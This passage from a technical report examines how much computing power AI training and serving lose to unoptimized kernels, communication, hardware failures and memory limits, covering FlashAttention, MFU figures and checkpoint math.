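An optimization setting then lets the compiler rearrange the machine code, and the next version divides the outermost loop among the cores. One attempt that divided the wrong loop took 532 seconds, almost ten times as long as a single core. The recursive version keeps splitting each matrix into quarters until the pieces fit in the cache, where the program can reuse them before fetching more. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. The compiler can insert them if the programmer allows it, but Chen gained almost another factor of 2 by choosing them by hand, rearranging the data in memory and testing many variants.

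Overall, the program became about 53,000 times faster. Moving from Python to C gained a factor of 18, a smaller share than people tend to assume. The other factor of about 2,900 came from work within C, where the plain program used one seven-thousandth of the machine's capacity. C also hides hardware such as caches, extra cores and vector units from the programmer, and using them takes a lot of code. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Numerical Methods* (2019), matrix multiplication grows from 10 lines to more than 130,000 in the tuned library ATLAS.

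The gap is wider on a newer server. In *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, Schardl (2023) ran the recursive version on a 48-core machine with wider vector units and 5.5 times the peak performance. The running time fell only from 1.30 to 1.09 seconds, so the share of peak dropped from 12.6% to 2.7%. Letting the compiler use the new vector instructions raised that share to 3.6%. A hand-written version took 0.052 seconds and reached 58%. The new hardware alone made the program 1.2 times faster, and rewriting it for that hardware made it another 21 times faster.

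Chen warns students that few programs have as much to gain as matrix multiplication, because most start from a better baseline. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) calls it a problem for which Python is "completely unsuited", so comparisons come out very exaggerated. Matrix multiplication is still relevant to AI, since neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on it.

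### Why AI has already used most of this reserve

Almost all deep learning code is in Python, but it can't also be made 50,000 times faster, because Python does very little of the work. To multiply matrices, a researcher writes one line that calls a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on an accelerator chip. The engineers who wrote the kernel have already arranged the memory accesses and divided the work among thousands of arithmetic units. The Python interpreter therefore processes one line instead of the 69 billion steps it went through in the MIT program.

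Programs made of many tiny operations can still lose most of a chip's speed to Python's overhead, but large operations lose little. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could multiply the MIT matrices in about 0.14 milliseconds. If Python needed 0.01 milliseconds to start the operation, that would add only 7% even if the chip had to wait, and it usually doesn't, because Python can queue the next operation in advance. But for matrices with 256 rows and columns, the arithmetic would take about 1/30,000 of a millisecond, so starting the operation would take about 300 times as long as the arithmetic itself.

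Leiserson and colleagues' matrix example fairly illustrates how much speed ordinary programs lose through lack of optimization, but it greatly overstates the speedup still available in AI training. Even Beam's MFU of 18% leaves room for less than a sixfold speedup. Slow kernels account for only part of that gap, because large clusters also lose time to communication and waiting.

### FlashAttention and the cost of moving data

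The best-known recent kernel improvement came from moving less data. In attention, the model scores each token against the others. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to average the information held at the other tokens.

For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table of scores has 67 million entries. At two bytes each, that is 134 megabytes for a single attention head, and a model runs many heads in parallel. Each input matrix takes only about 2 megabytes for a head of a common size. A straightforward program writes the table to the chip's main memory, reads it back to compute the weights, writes those out, and reads them again for the averaging, which leaves the arithmetic units idle for much of this time.

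Tri Dao and co-authors published FlashAttention in 2022. Their kernel works through the table in small tiles that fit in fast memory on the chip, and never stores the whole table. Softmax makes this awkward, because each weight depends on the sum over an entire row, and the kernel sees only part of the row at a time. The solution is to keep three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far (m), the sum so far (ℓ) and the unfinished average (O). For each new tile with scores S and values V, the kernel computes

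$$m' = \max(m,\ \max_j S_j)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{S_j-m'}$$

$$O' = e^{m-m'}\,O + \sum_j e^{S_j-m'}\,V_j$$

Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from overflowing. If a new tile contains a larger score, the factor $e^{m-m'}$ shrinks the old totals to the same scale. After the last tile, O divided by ℓ equals the result from the full table, apart from rounding. FlashAttention doesn't store the scores, so during training the backward pass has to compute them again. This raises its matrix multiplications from four to five, but FlashAttention still finishes sooner than a method that stores the full table.

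Later versions of FlashAttention had to adapt to new chips. As Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) recount in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, FlashAttention-2 divided the work better in 2023. In 2024, FlashAttention-3 overlapped the matrix multiplications with softmax on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Between Hopper's H100 and the B200 from the next generation, Blackwell, peak 16-bit matrix speed rose from 1 to 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But FlashAttention-4's developers point out in a post that the number of units for computing exponentials and the bandwidth of the memory shared within the chip stayed the same. Softmax, which uses those exponentials, had therefore become a bottleneck.

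*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the kernel for this imbalance. Among other changes, it computes some of the exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions, and skips rescaling when it isn't needed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the kernel reaches at best 1,613 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 71% of the hardware's peak, and runs up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library.

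By September 2026 the remaining gains had become small. Stashuk and colleagues beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% across their own set of tests. For attention in which every token can draw on every other, they subtracted a constant chosen in advance instead of tracking the largest score, which works as long as the scores stay within a safe range. Language models usually need causal attention, in which a token can draw only on earlier ones. For causal attention, their forward pass was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4's and their backward pass was 8% faster. In one profile of the unrestricted forward pass, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of 2,125 cycles, so perfect scheduling could add only 3.7% at that clock speed.

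These gains don't transfer well even between closely related chips. NVIDIA's B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so tricks for avoiding exponentials help less on the B300. *FLAMIA* (2026) presents a low-precision attention kernel that was 2% to 9% faster than the fastest alternative on the B200. On the B300, it was up to 13% slower than the best alternative for texts of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

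A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the job. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) rewrote an attention kernel in two steps and cut its time from 97 to 46.7 milliseconds. Throughput for the whole model rose from 3,412 to 3,642 tokens per second per chip, a gain of 6.7%. If the faster kernel accounts for the whole gain, the original kernel took about 12% of the total time, and even an instantaneous kernel would have made training only 14% faster.

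### Keeping convenience without losing speed

Compilers and kernel languages are meant to spare researchers this work. PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning framework, has included a compiler since 2023. It records the sequence of operations as a Python program runs and turns them into fewer, larger kernels. Merging operations reduces the time spent starting kernels and reading and writing memory, while researchers still write ordinary Python.

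In 2019, Philippe Tillet, H. T. Kung and David Cox introduced Triton, a language for people who write their own kernels. The programmer describes what happens to a tile of data, and the compiler divides the work among the chip's threads. Writing a kernel this way takes far less effort, but the kernel can be much slower on the newest hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that FlashAttention-4 ran up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version.

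More recent languages give control back to the programmer. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in CuTe-DSL, which looks like Python but exposes the chip's details. According to the same guide, CuTe-DSL compiles 20 to 30 times faster than the usual C++, which matters to people who test hundreds of variants. Stashuk and colleagues used TLX, an extension of Triton in which the programmer assigns on-chip memory and decides which groups of threads wait for which. *CAKE* (2026), a paper on combining compilers with AI agents, also cites Gluon, a lower-level language built on Triton's compiler, as well as Helion and cuTile.

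The fastest kernels are now written in a Python-like language, which is convenient mostly for its notation and quick compiling. Programmers still have to know how many cycles an exponential takes. According to *AVO* (2026), improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep hardware expertise, a broad search through different strategies, and repeated debugging and profiling. The general-purpose layers will probably catch up eventually, as compilers incorporate these optimizations, but by then a new chip may have changed which optimizations matter.

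### The hardware lottery

Specialization has a drawback that doesn't appear in measurements of speed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hardware and software held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices because all the data had to pass through one narrow channel to memory. The popular AI languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules and made neural networks cumbersome to write. Neural networks advanced rapidly after researchers began running them on graphics chips developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team solved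 the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker fears that AI chips will hold back other ideas, as ordinary processors held back neural networks. By Hooker's 2020 figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to design, and pays off only if its use lasts more than three years. Designers therefore optimize for models that already have customers. Capsule networks, meant to improve the recognition of rotated objects in images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on accelerators built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which could turn out better in the long run than the usual way of generating text but lacks efficient hardware.

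This argument is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different chips, as Hooker acknowledges. Capsule networks may have failed because they weren't good enough. Neural networks did win in the end, once somebody found suitable hardware. This fits Sutton's claim that methods able to use more computation prevail over the long run, though Hooker adds that the wait can last 30 years.

Software can create a milder version of the lottery, which lasts only until someone writes a suitable kernel. *FlashNext-RL* trained a model in which each token attends to selected blocks of text. The NVIDIA kernels it tried for this kind of attention were designed for the memory layout of DeepSeek's models, so the data had to be padded to fit. Its own Triton kernel was 1.58 times as fast at a length of 16,000 tokens. A team without kernel engineers might have concluded that the model design was slow.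 Moving to another chip can require a new kernel, even within one product line. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels written for consumer Blackwell graphics cards cannot fully exploit Blackwell data center chips.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is a limited measure because a developer may have chosen a model for how well it runs on the chip. A different design could use half as much of the chip's peak speed and still learn more from each dollar of compute, and MFU would not show this.

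### Are token-hungry agents a new case?

An agent puts a slow, expensive layer between a request and the machine. One user asked a personal agent for a reminder to buy milk. The agent spent nearly $20 overnight by repeatedly querying a large model, at $0.75 per query, to check whether it was daytime, which any computer can do with its clock. Another user had a model running on a home computer convert recipes from one file format to another. The model took ten minutes per file and made mistakes. A conversion script then processed 70 files per second, which is 42,000 times as fast and close to the full speedup in the MIT example.

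These are anecdotes about using a model for the wrong job, and they don't show that agents in general are getting more wasteful. Larus's reply to Wirth also applies to agents. People use more machine time to save their own, as programmers did when they moved to high-level languages, and this can be worthwhile even when the amount of machine time looks absurd.

A better test than counting tokens would give successive agents the same tasks and record the compute, or at least the cost, of each acceptable result. Suppose a new agent costs $2 per attempt and its predecessor cost $1 (all numbers here are invented). On an easy task, the old agent succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 95%, so the cost of a success rises from $1.11 to $2.11. The same work has become more expensive, as in Wirth's law. On a hard task, the old agent succeeds 5% of the time and the new one 50%, so the cost of a success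 falls from $20 to $4. Here the extra tokens are useful, as the extra processor speed was in much of Larus's accounting.

Falling prices would complicate the comparison, so the test should track tokens, compute per token and price separately. If tokens get cheaper and agents use correspondingly more of them on tasks that earlier agents could already do, they fit Myhrvold's description of software as a gas. It would also matter whether users can avoid the expense. Someone with an easy task can often pick a smaller model, but a Windows user who needed the new version had to buy the memory it required.

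Agents could also make software faster. Programmers accepted slow code because careful tuning took too much of their time, and agents may greatly reduce that time. Some of this has begun with kernels. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) used generative AI to help develop its code. If an agent spends a million tokens writing a fast program that then runs for years without calling a model, the cost per result may end up far below that of the software it replaced. A fair test has to count those later runs, because the initial spending looks wasteful on its own.

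## How much computing power is lost in training and serving

The best attention kernels reach about 70% of a chip's peak speed, but the larger training runs whose developers published figures in 2026 reached only about 18% to 33%, counting just the model's own arithmetic. Breakdowns reduced the useful total further. The loss comes partly from software that engineers could improve, partly from physical limits, and partly from design choices that developers would make again.

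### MFU in published runs

Two runs from 2024 are the usual points of comparison. ByteDance used its MegaScale system to train a dense model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 chips at an MFU of 55.2%. Meta trained Llama 3, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 chips at an MFU of 38% to 43%.

More recent figures are lower. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) covers 608 jobs that one research group ran over two weeks in 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 H100s each. The mean was 25.1%, with a wide spread. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 27% to 30% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 20% to 33% for one with 70 billion. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21% for pretraining on up to 512 chips. Beam reached 21% while running steadily, but slow restarts lowered its average to 18%.

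These numbers don't show that engineers have got worse at tuning. MegaScale and Llama 3 were flagship projects of two very large companies, while the later figures include start-ups, public institutions and everyday research jobs. Model designs have also changed, as the next part explains. The peak speed used as the denominator can also be unattainable. The Apertus chips run under a power cap of 660 watts per module, so they could not reach their nominal speed even with perfect software.

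MFU also depends on which operations developers count. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained the model on texts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000. But Reflection's formula leaves out attention, which takes a growing share of the arithmetic as texts get longer, so part of that fall comes from uncounted work.

Small clusters have this problem too. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five models trained on four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reached 12.4%, probably because it gave the chips too little work at once. Models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters reached about 51%, and one with 6 billion fell back to 41.8%.

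### Communication, idle stages and memory

Large models have to run on many chips. A full checkpoint of Beam takes 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per parameter, because training needs high-precision copies and running averages as well as the parameters. Just holding it would take nearly 100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Engineers can split the work in several ways, all of which add time.

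In data parallelism, groups of chips process different text and then average their corrections to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb that 64 chips lose 10% to 15% of their computing power to communication when the groups also divide the stored parameters among themselves. It also warns that assigning machines at random on a 512-chip cluster can make a job take two or three times as long, because the traffic has to cross congested parts of the network.

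In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of text reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. With p stages and m pieces of text per step, the simplest schedule leaves each stage idle for this share of the time:

$$\text{idle share} = \frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

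With four stages and 12 pieces, the share is 3/15, or 20%, the middle of the guide's 15% to 25% range for four stages. With 57 pieces, it falls to 5%. But more pieces mean either a larger batch, which beyond some size adds little to what the model learns per step, or smaller pieces, which chips process less efficiently.

Limited memory also wastes computing power. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which can take up more than 130 gigabytes per chip for a model of 685 billion parameters, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The software can discard some results and recompute them later, but MFU doesn't count the repeated arithmetic. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, training takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so MFU cannot exceed 75% even if the chips run at peak speed.

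Mixture-of-experts models make all of this harder. NVIDIA's report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3 as its main example. The model has 685 billion parameters to store and move, but only 37 billion are used to process each token. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back, which can take up to 60% of training time without optimization. Matrix multiplication accounts for about 70% of running time in Llama 3 but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3.

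New hardware solved part of this problem. Each H100 machine contains eight chips, so experts spread over 64 chips span eight machines. With the standard software, the traffic between them would take nearly half of each step. In a GB200 rack, fast links connect 72 chips, so all of this traffic stays inside the rack. But the ordinary processors that issue commands could not keep up with the faster chips and became a new bottleneck. NVIDIA's engineers ended up with quite different software for the two machines.

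A benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200 chips reached 857 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip at 16 bits, or 34% of the peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵, with tokens forced to spread evenly over the experts. Beam's 21% comes from a real run on 6,144 chips of a closely related type. Because the models differ, the two figures don't measure exactly how much a real run loses compared with a benchmark, but they suggest it is a lot.

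Many of the gains engineers find are small and specific. Reflection's engineers noticed that one kernel, which only rescales numbers between layers, kept so much of each chip busy that communication could not run at the same time. Replacing the kernel shortened every step by 10%.

Developers may also accept a lower MFU deliberately. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) charges each model design for the hardware time it uses:

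$$C_{\text{cost}} = \frac{C_{\text{model}}}{\text{MFU} \times \text{goodput}}$$

In one comparison of two mixture-of-experts designs, the first had the lower loss for a given amount of model arithmetic. The second ran at a higher MFU, so it got about 1.2 times as much arithmetic from the same hardware, and it came out ahead over a longer run. The first would have won if its advantage in loss at equal arithmetic had been big enough.

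### How often a large cluster breaks down

If each chip causes an interruption once every T years on average, and the interruptions are independent, a cluster of N chips has one every T/N years. Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Multiplying by 16,384 chips gives 5.8 years per chip. (That includes each chip's share of the cables, switches and software around it.)

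*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78% of them. The chips' own memory was the most common cause, at 22.9%, and software bugs caused 7.1%. The paper's estimate for 100,000 chips is one interruption every 18 minutes.

| Cluster | Chips | Interruptions | Years per chip |
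|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 5.8 |
| Meta's later run | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 9.5, with 8 chips per server |
| Beam's pretraining | 6,144 | 103 in 21.9 days | 3.6 |
| Meta's figure for a larger cluster | 100,000 | one every 18 minutes | 3.4 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the second. At the failure rate of the 32,000-chip run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would break down every 50 minutes. Newer equipment or a network spanning several buildings might explain the difference.

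Hardware causes a smaller share of interruptions in everyday work than in these flagship runs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's system identified 38,236 failures with a clear error message and 5,948 without one over three months, across 778,135 jobs. Ordinary processors that were overloaded or out of memory accounted for 21% of all incidents. In another 17%, engineers deliberately stopped a job to change the code or data. In large jobs, the users' own code caused 41 of 62 "illegal memory access" errors, even though the name suggests a broken chip.

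### What each breakdown costs

In large runs hardware usually breaks first, but software decides how much time the break costs. A conventional job stops on every chip when one fails, because each step needs results from all of them. The share of time lost is roughly

$$\text{share lost} \approx \frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau/2 + R}{M}$$

where M is the time between failures, τ the time between checkpoints, δ how long training pauses to save one, and R how long recovery takes. The τ/2 appears because a failure strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, and the cluster has to repeat that work. Saving often wastes time on saving, while saving rarely wastes time on repetition. The best compromise is a rule that John Young published in 1974:

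$$\tau = \sqrt{2\,\delta M}$$

If training fails every 3.1 hours on average, as Llama 3's did, and each save pauses it for a hypothetical 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is about 14 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then take up 7% of the time. If the software copies the model in the background and cuts the pause to 3 seconds, the best interval falls to about 4 minutes and the lost time to 2%. Wan and colleagues saved after every step, with an overhead below 0.9%. Their system kept one job on 9,600 chips productive for 97% of a three-month run.

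Recovery time is harder to reduce. Beam's pretraining took a median of 9.7 minutes to resume after an interruption, and more than half of that time went to detecting the failure, clearing away the old job and finding machines. It then took 50 minutes to get back to 95% of full speed, and the job crashed again 19 times before recovery was complete. About a third of the 23% missing from Beam's goodput came from Reflection using the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, rather than from failures.

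Reflection's engineers relaunched the job for the final fifth of the steps with better alerts and fault detection and a different checkpoint frequency. Goodput rose from 73% to 92%. That stretch lasted only 3.4 days, so luck may have contributed, but the improvement is unusually direct evidence of what software can recover on the same cluster.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to recover. Meta's software took 17 seconds to connect 16,000 chips to one another and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000. Salpekar and colleagues put the whole recovery at 10 minutes for a cluster of the larger size. If that cluster fails every 18 minutes, it does productive work for only 8 of those minutes, or 44% of the time.

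Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into replicas of several thousand chips, each holding a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts, while the others continue. The returning replica copies the current model from the others while they compute the next step. It contributes a correction of zero to that step, so it ends up with exactly the same model as the others. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises productive time to 80%. They found no significant harm to the model, though they extrapolated this from tests on 256 chips. If failures came every 50 minutes instead of every 18, the old design would also reach 80% productive time, and the new one 94%.

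The drop to 40% goodput at 2.4 million chips in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also depends on the assumed failure rate of one interruption per chip per year, which is several times higher than any rate in the table. At Beam's rate, 2.4 million chips would break down about as often as 670,000 do in the simulation, where the same conventional design has a goodput of roughly two thirds. The comparison between designs depends less on this rate. A job that cannot continue with fewer chips does even worse than the conventional design, with goodput of 18% at the largest size. As a rule of thumb, a system with 16 independent groups does about as well as a single group with a sixteenth of the chips.

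*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a ByteDance finding that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs. Even in these cases, existing systems load an old checkpoint and repeat the lost work. In one of the paper's tests, recovery took 88 seconds, 53 of them spent repeating work. On a cluster of 131,072 chips with a failure every 14 minutes, recoveries of that length would take up 10.6% of the time. The paper's system, also called Leto, keeps the current model in memory outside the running program and has a second program ready to take over after a crash. In simulation, it kept that cluster productive more than 95% of the time, but it doesn't help when the chips themselves are broken.

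### Faults that raise no alarm

A faulty chip is harder to find when it doesn't fail visibly. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defective chip at ByteDance that froze every machine in a job almost simultaneously, without an error message. The job ended ten minutes later, when a timer in the communication software ran out. Engineers couldn't tell from the log which machine was at fault, and they reproduced the problem only after more than six hours of test training. The paper's tool now records how far each transfer has got. It detects such problems within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identifies the responsible chip within 20 seconds in 60%.

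Other faults slow the job down without stopping it. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips had a slow component, and these jobs finished 35% late on average. Another study it cites found that slow workers wasted 10.4% of all chip hours in a company's training clusters. That study attributed the slowdowns mainly to uneven division of the work and pauses for memory cleanup, which are software problems.

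Heat or a failing optical cable can also slow a network link without breaking it. Communication software normally plans its routes once, at the start. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cluster of 16 chips in which one chip's link lost half or more of its capacity, and the whole exchange of data slowed to the speed of that link. Changing only the software, so that it planned new routes from live measurements, made simulated training runs up to 4.99 times as fast with the bad link still in place.

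Silent data corruption is the most troublesome fault because the chip keeps running at full speed while producing wrong results. One flipped bit can turn 3.141 into 3,248. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-PRISM* that Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to such errors, and that Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models. They also simulated defects in H100 circuits and injected the resulting errors into 7,664 training runs. Training usually withstood rare errors, but faults in certain circuits could ruin a run even at moderate rates, and the effects also depended on the number format.

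During Meta's 32,000-chip run, corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Finding the cause took from several hours to several days. At Lablup, three of 63 machines similarly accounted for more than half of the times operators took a machine out of service.

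### Waiting for data and for slow attempts

Text pretraining requires little storage bandwidth. If each token takes four bytes, a cluster that processes 6.7 million tokens per second, like the hypothetical one at the start of this report, needs only about 27 megabytes per second, a rate one ordinary disk can deliver. When text pretraining waits for input, coordination is a more likely cause than data volume.

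Lablup's engineers found that so many processes competed for the same file locks at startup that loading the data took more than eight hours. On 60 machines with eight chips each, a delay that long wastes over 3,800 chip-hours. The engineers also ran into a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four machines, and five organizations had to pool their measurements to diagnose it.

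Even monitoring can delay the chips' work. At about 6,000 chips, gathering statistics the usual way took Reflection around 15 seconds for each step it measured, so its engineers at first measured only one step in a hundred. After they rewrote the system to combine many small messages into a few large ones, gathering them took about one second.

Reinforcement learning leaves chips idle for a different reason. In the simplest design, the model makes a batch of attempts, and training begins when the last one finishes. If most attempts take ten minutes and a few take an hour, the chips that finish early sit idle for 50 minutes, and so do the chips that update the model. AReaL, a 2025 system that runs attempts and updates at the same time, was up to 2.77 times as fast as systems that wait, on the same number of chips.

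The drawback of running both at once is that some attempts come from an outdated version of the model. Throughout Beam's training, Reflection's engineers had to keep adjusting the number of attempts in progress. With too few, the updating chips ran out of attempts to process, and with too many, the attempts were more outdated. Once the serving chips were at capacity, additional attempts only added delay. The engineers also changed the number of updating chips several times.

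Each coding attempt also needs a temporary computer on which the model can run programs. Reflection drew these from more than 20 clusters of ordinary machines in four regions, and had to keep copies of common software nearby so that attempts could start quickly. Expensive AI chips can sit idle while these cheaper machines download files.

### Why serving uses so little of a chip

When a model writes an answer, the chip often can't avoid running well below its peak speed. The model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip reads all the working parameters from memory and does about 2 FLOP with each. At 16 bits, a parameter takes two bytes, so the chip does about one FLOP per byte it reads.

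An H100 can do 989 × 10¹² FLOP and read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Serving a single user takes only about one FLOP per byte read, so it can use at most about 0.3% of the chip's peak speed. No kernel can raise this limit, because the chip is already reading memory at full speed.

Batching helps because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for many users. The benefit is limited because the model also stores data about each user's text (the KV cache), which other users can't share. The following figures are for a hypothetical dense model with 8 billion parameters, whose KV cache takes up one gigabyte for a text of 8,000 tokens. They assume perfect software and leave out the arithmetic of attention.

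| Users at once | Text per user | Data read per step | Tokens per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very short | 16 GB | 209 | 0.3% |
| 32 | very short | 16 GB | 6,700 | 11% |
| 32 | 8,000 tokens | 48 GB | 2,230 | 3.6% |
| 64 | 8,000 tokens | 80 GB | 2,680 | 4.3% |

With long texts, going from 32 users to 64 on an H100 raises total throughput by only 20%, slows each user's answer by 40%, and fills the GPU's memory. A provider that promises fast answers has to stop well before that point.

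Software can still help by reducing how much data the chip reads for each token. Reflection offers a version of Beam that stores its experts in 4-bit numbers, which shrinks the files from 934 to about 274 gibibytes. It also supplies a small 1.9-billion-parameter model that predicts several tokens ahead. The large model checks these predictions in one pass, so reading its parameters once can yield several tokens.

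A chip comes much closer to its peak speed when processing a prompt than when generating text, because it can process thousands of input tokens together. Agents have a lot of input to process, because they resubmit a growing history with every action. During Beam's reinforcement learning, the serving software found over 94% of that history in its cache, but for much of the run the new input still exceeded the text the model generated. A long prompt on one chip can also delay text generation on others. Reflection's engineers dealt with this by processing prompts in coordinated waves.

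A fair measure of serving software would compare the tokens it delivers with the maximum that the chip's memory allows at the same speed per user, because the share of peak FLOP/s used mostly reflects the kind of work the chip was doing.

### Chips with younger software

Nearly all the figures so far come from NVIDIA chips, for which programmers have been writing and tuning software since 2007. Rival chips can have higher advertised speeds but run slower in practice. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis measured large 16-bit matrix multiplications on AMD's MI300X. The chip reached about 620 × 10¹² FLOP/s out of an advertised 1,307 × 10¹², or 47%. NVIDIA's H100 reached about 720 × 10¹² out of 989 × 10¹², or 73%. AMD's chip thus had an advertised speed a third higher than NVIDIA's but delivered 14% less. Software may not explain all of AMD's shortfall, since power limits may account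 for part of it, and the gap may have changed in the two years since the test.

Huawei's work on its Ascend chips suggests how much of such a gap engineers can close. In 2025 its researchers trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Their first version ran at an MFU of 18.9%, and tuning raised this to 30.0%. That is higher than Beam reached on much newer NVIDIA hardware, although a slower chip is easier to keep busy.

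Intel's researchers had to write their own training library for the Aurora supercomputer. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) report that training kept about 90% of its speed per GPU tile (a part of a chip) when they went from 384 to 12,288 tiles. This shows that the network and library scale well. But a slow program can also scale perfectly, so the result doesn't show how fast each tile was to begin with.

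Anthropic said in 2024 that its own engineers were writing low-level kernels for Amazon's Trainium chip and contributing to Amazon's software. A company that spends billions on chips can pay for this extra work, but a university group usually can't, so the useful speed it gets from a rival chip is limited to what the public software delivers at the time.

### How much is left to gain

Published figures suggest that training could do about twice as much useful arithmetic on the same hardware. Beam's pretraining used 14% of peak computing power for useful arithmetic. It would have reached 19% if it had sustained its steady MFU and the goodput of its final days throughout. If it had also matched the 34% MFU of NVIDIA's benchmark, it would have reached 31%, or 2.3 times the actual figure. A dense run at 40% MFU has less room to improve, since matching MegaScale's 55% would increase its useful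 arithmetic by only 38%. Ordinary research jobs, such as those that averaged 25%, probably have more to gain than flagship runs because fewer people have tuned them.

Moving to number formats with fewer bits could add more than any of this. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out that a training run in 4-bit arithmetic can exceed 100% MFU when measured against the 16-bit peak. The hardware already exists, and the hard part is keeping the model learning properly.

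Published data are not yet enough to tell whether the losses are growing. Comparing a developer's figures across generations of chips would show this only if the developer counted FLOP the same way throughout and included every hour of chip time in the denominator. The developer would also have to report how many failures occurred and how many minutes were lost to each, because high goodput can come from either reliable hardware or quick recovery. For reinforcement learning, the most useful addition would be the hours that chips spend waiting for attempts to finish. Reflection and Meta have published more of this data than most developers, but the companies with the most capable models have published very little.

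## Whether recent gains came from more compute or better methods

A training method that needs half the compute to reach the same result helps as much as doubling the number of chips. Researchers have measured the gains from better methods fairly well for small public models. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, outsiders have to infer those gains from a few curves, and they disagree about why the curves became steeper in late 2025 and 2026.

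### Comparing an old method with a new one

To measure how much a new method improves compute efficiency, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and fit a scaling law to the results. They then train a model with the new method and use the scaling law to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. If the new method used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the old one would have needed 10²⁰, compute efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5.

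Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. In the scaling law L = E + A·C⁻ᵇ, with an invented b of 0.05, a change that removes 5% of the loss above E saves as much compute as

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.95}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 2.8$$

times the original run. For the same reason, an error of only 1% in measuring that part of the loss shifts the estimated gain by about 22%.

The score also has to be comparable between the two models. Pretraining loss is comparable if both models predict the same text, split into the same tokens, and neither has trained on text unusually similar to the test text. These conditions rarely hold outside controlled experiments.

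### Better data against better models

Patel and Han separated the effects of model recipes and data by pairing every year's public recipe with every year's public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and they changed both the network's design and the optimizer, the rule that updates its parameters. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections such as UltraFineWeb filter scrapes of the whole internet, for example with a small model trained to predict which text will improve a language model.

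At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. If the gains multiply, better methods raised compute efficiency about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold per year.

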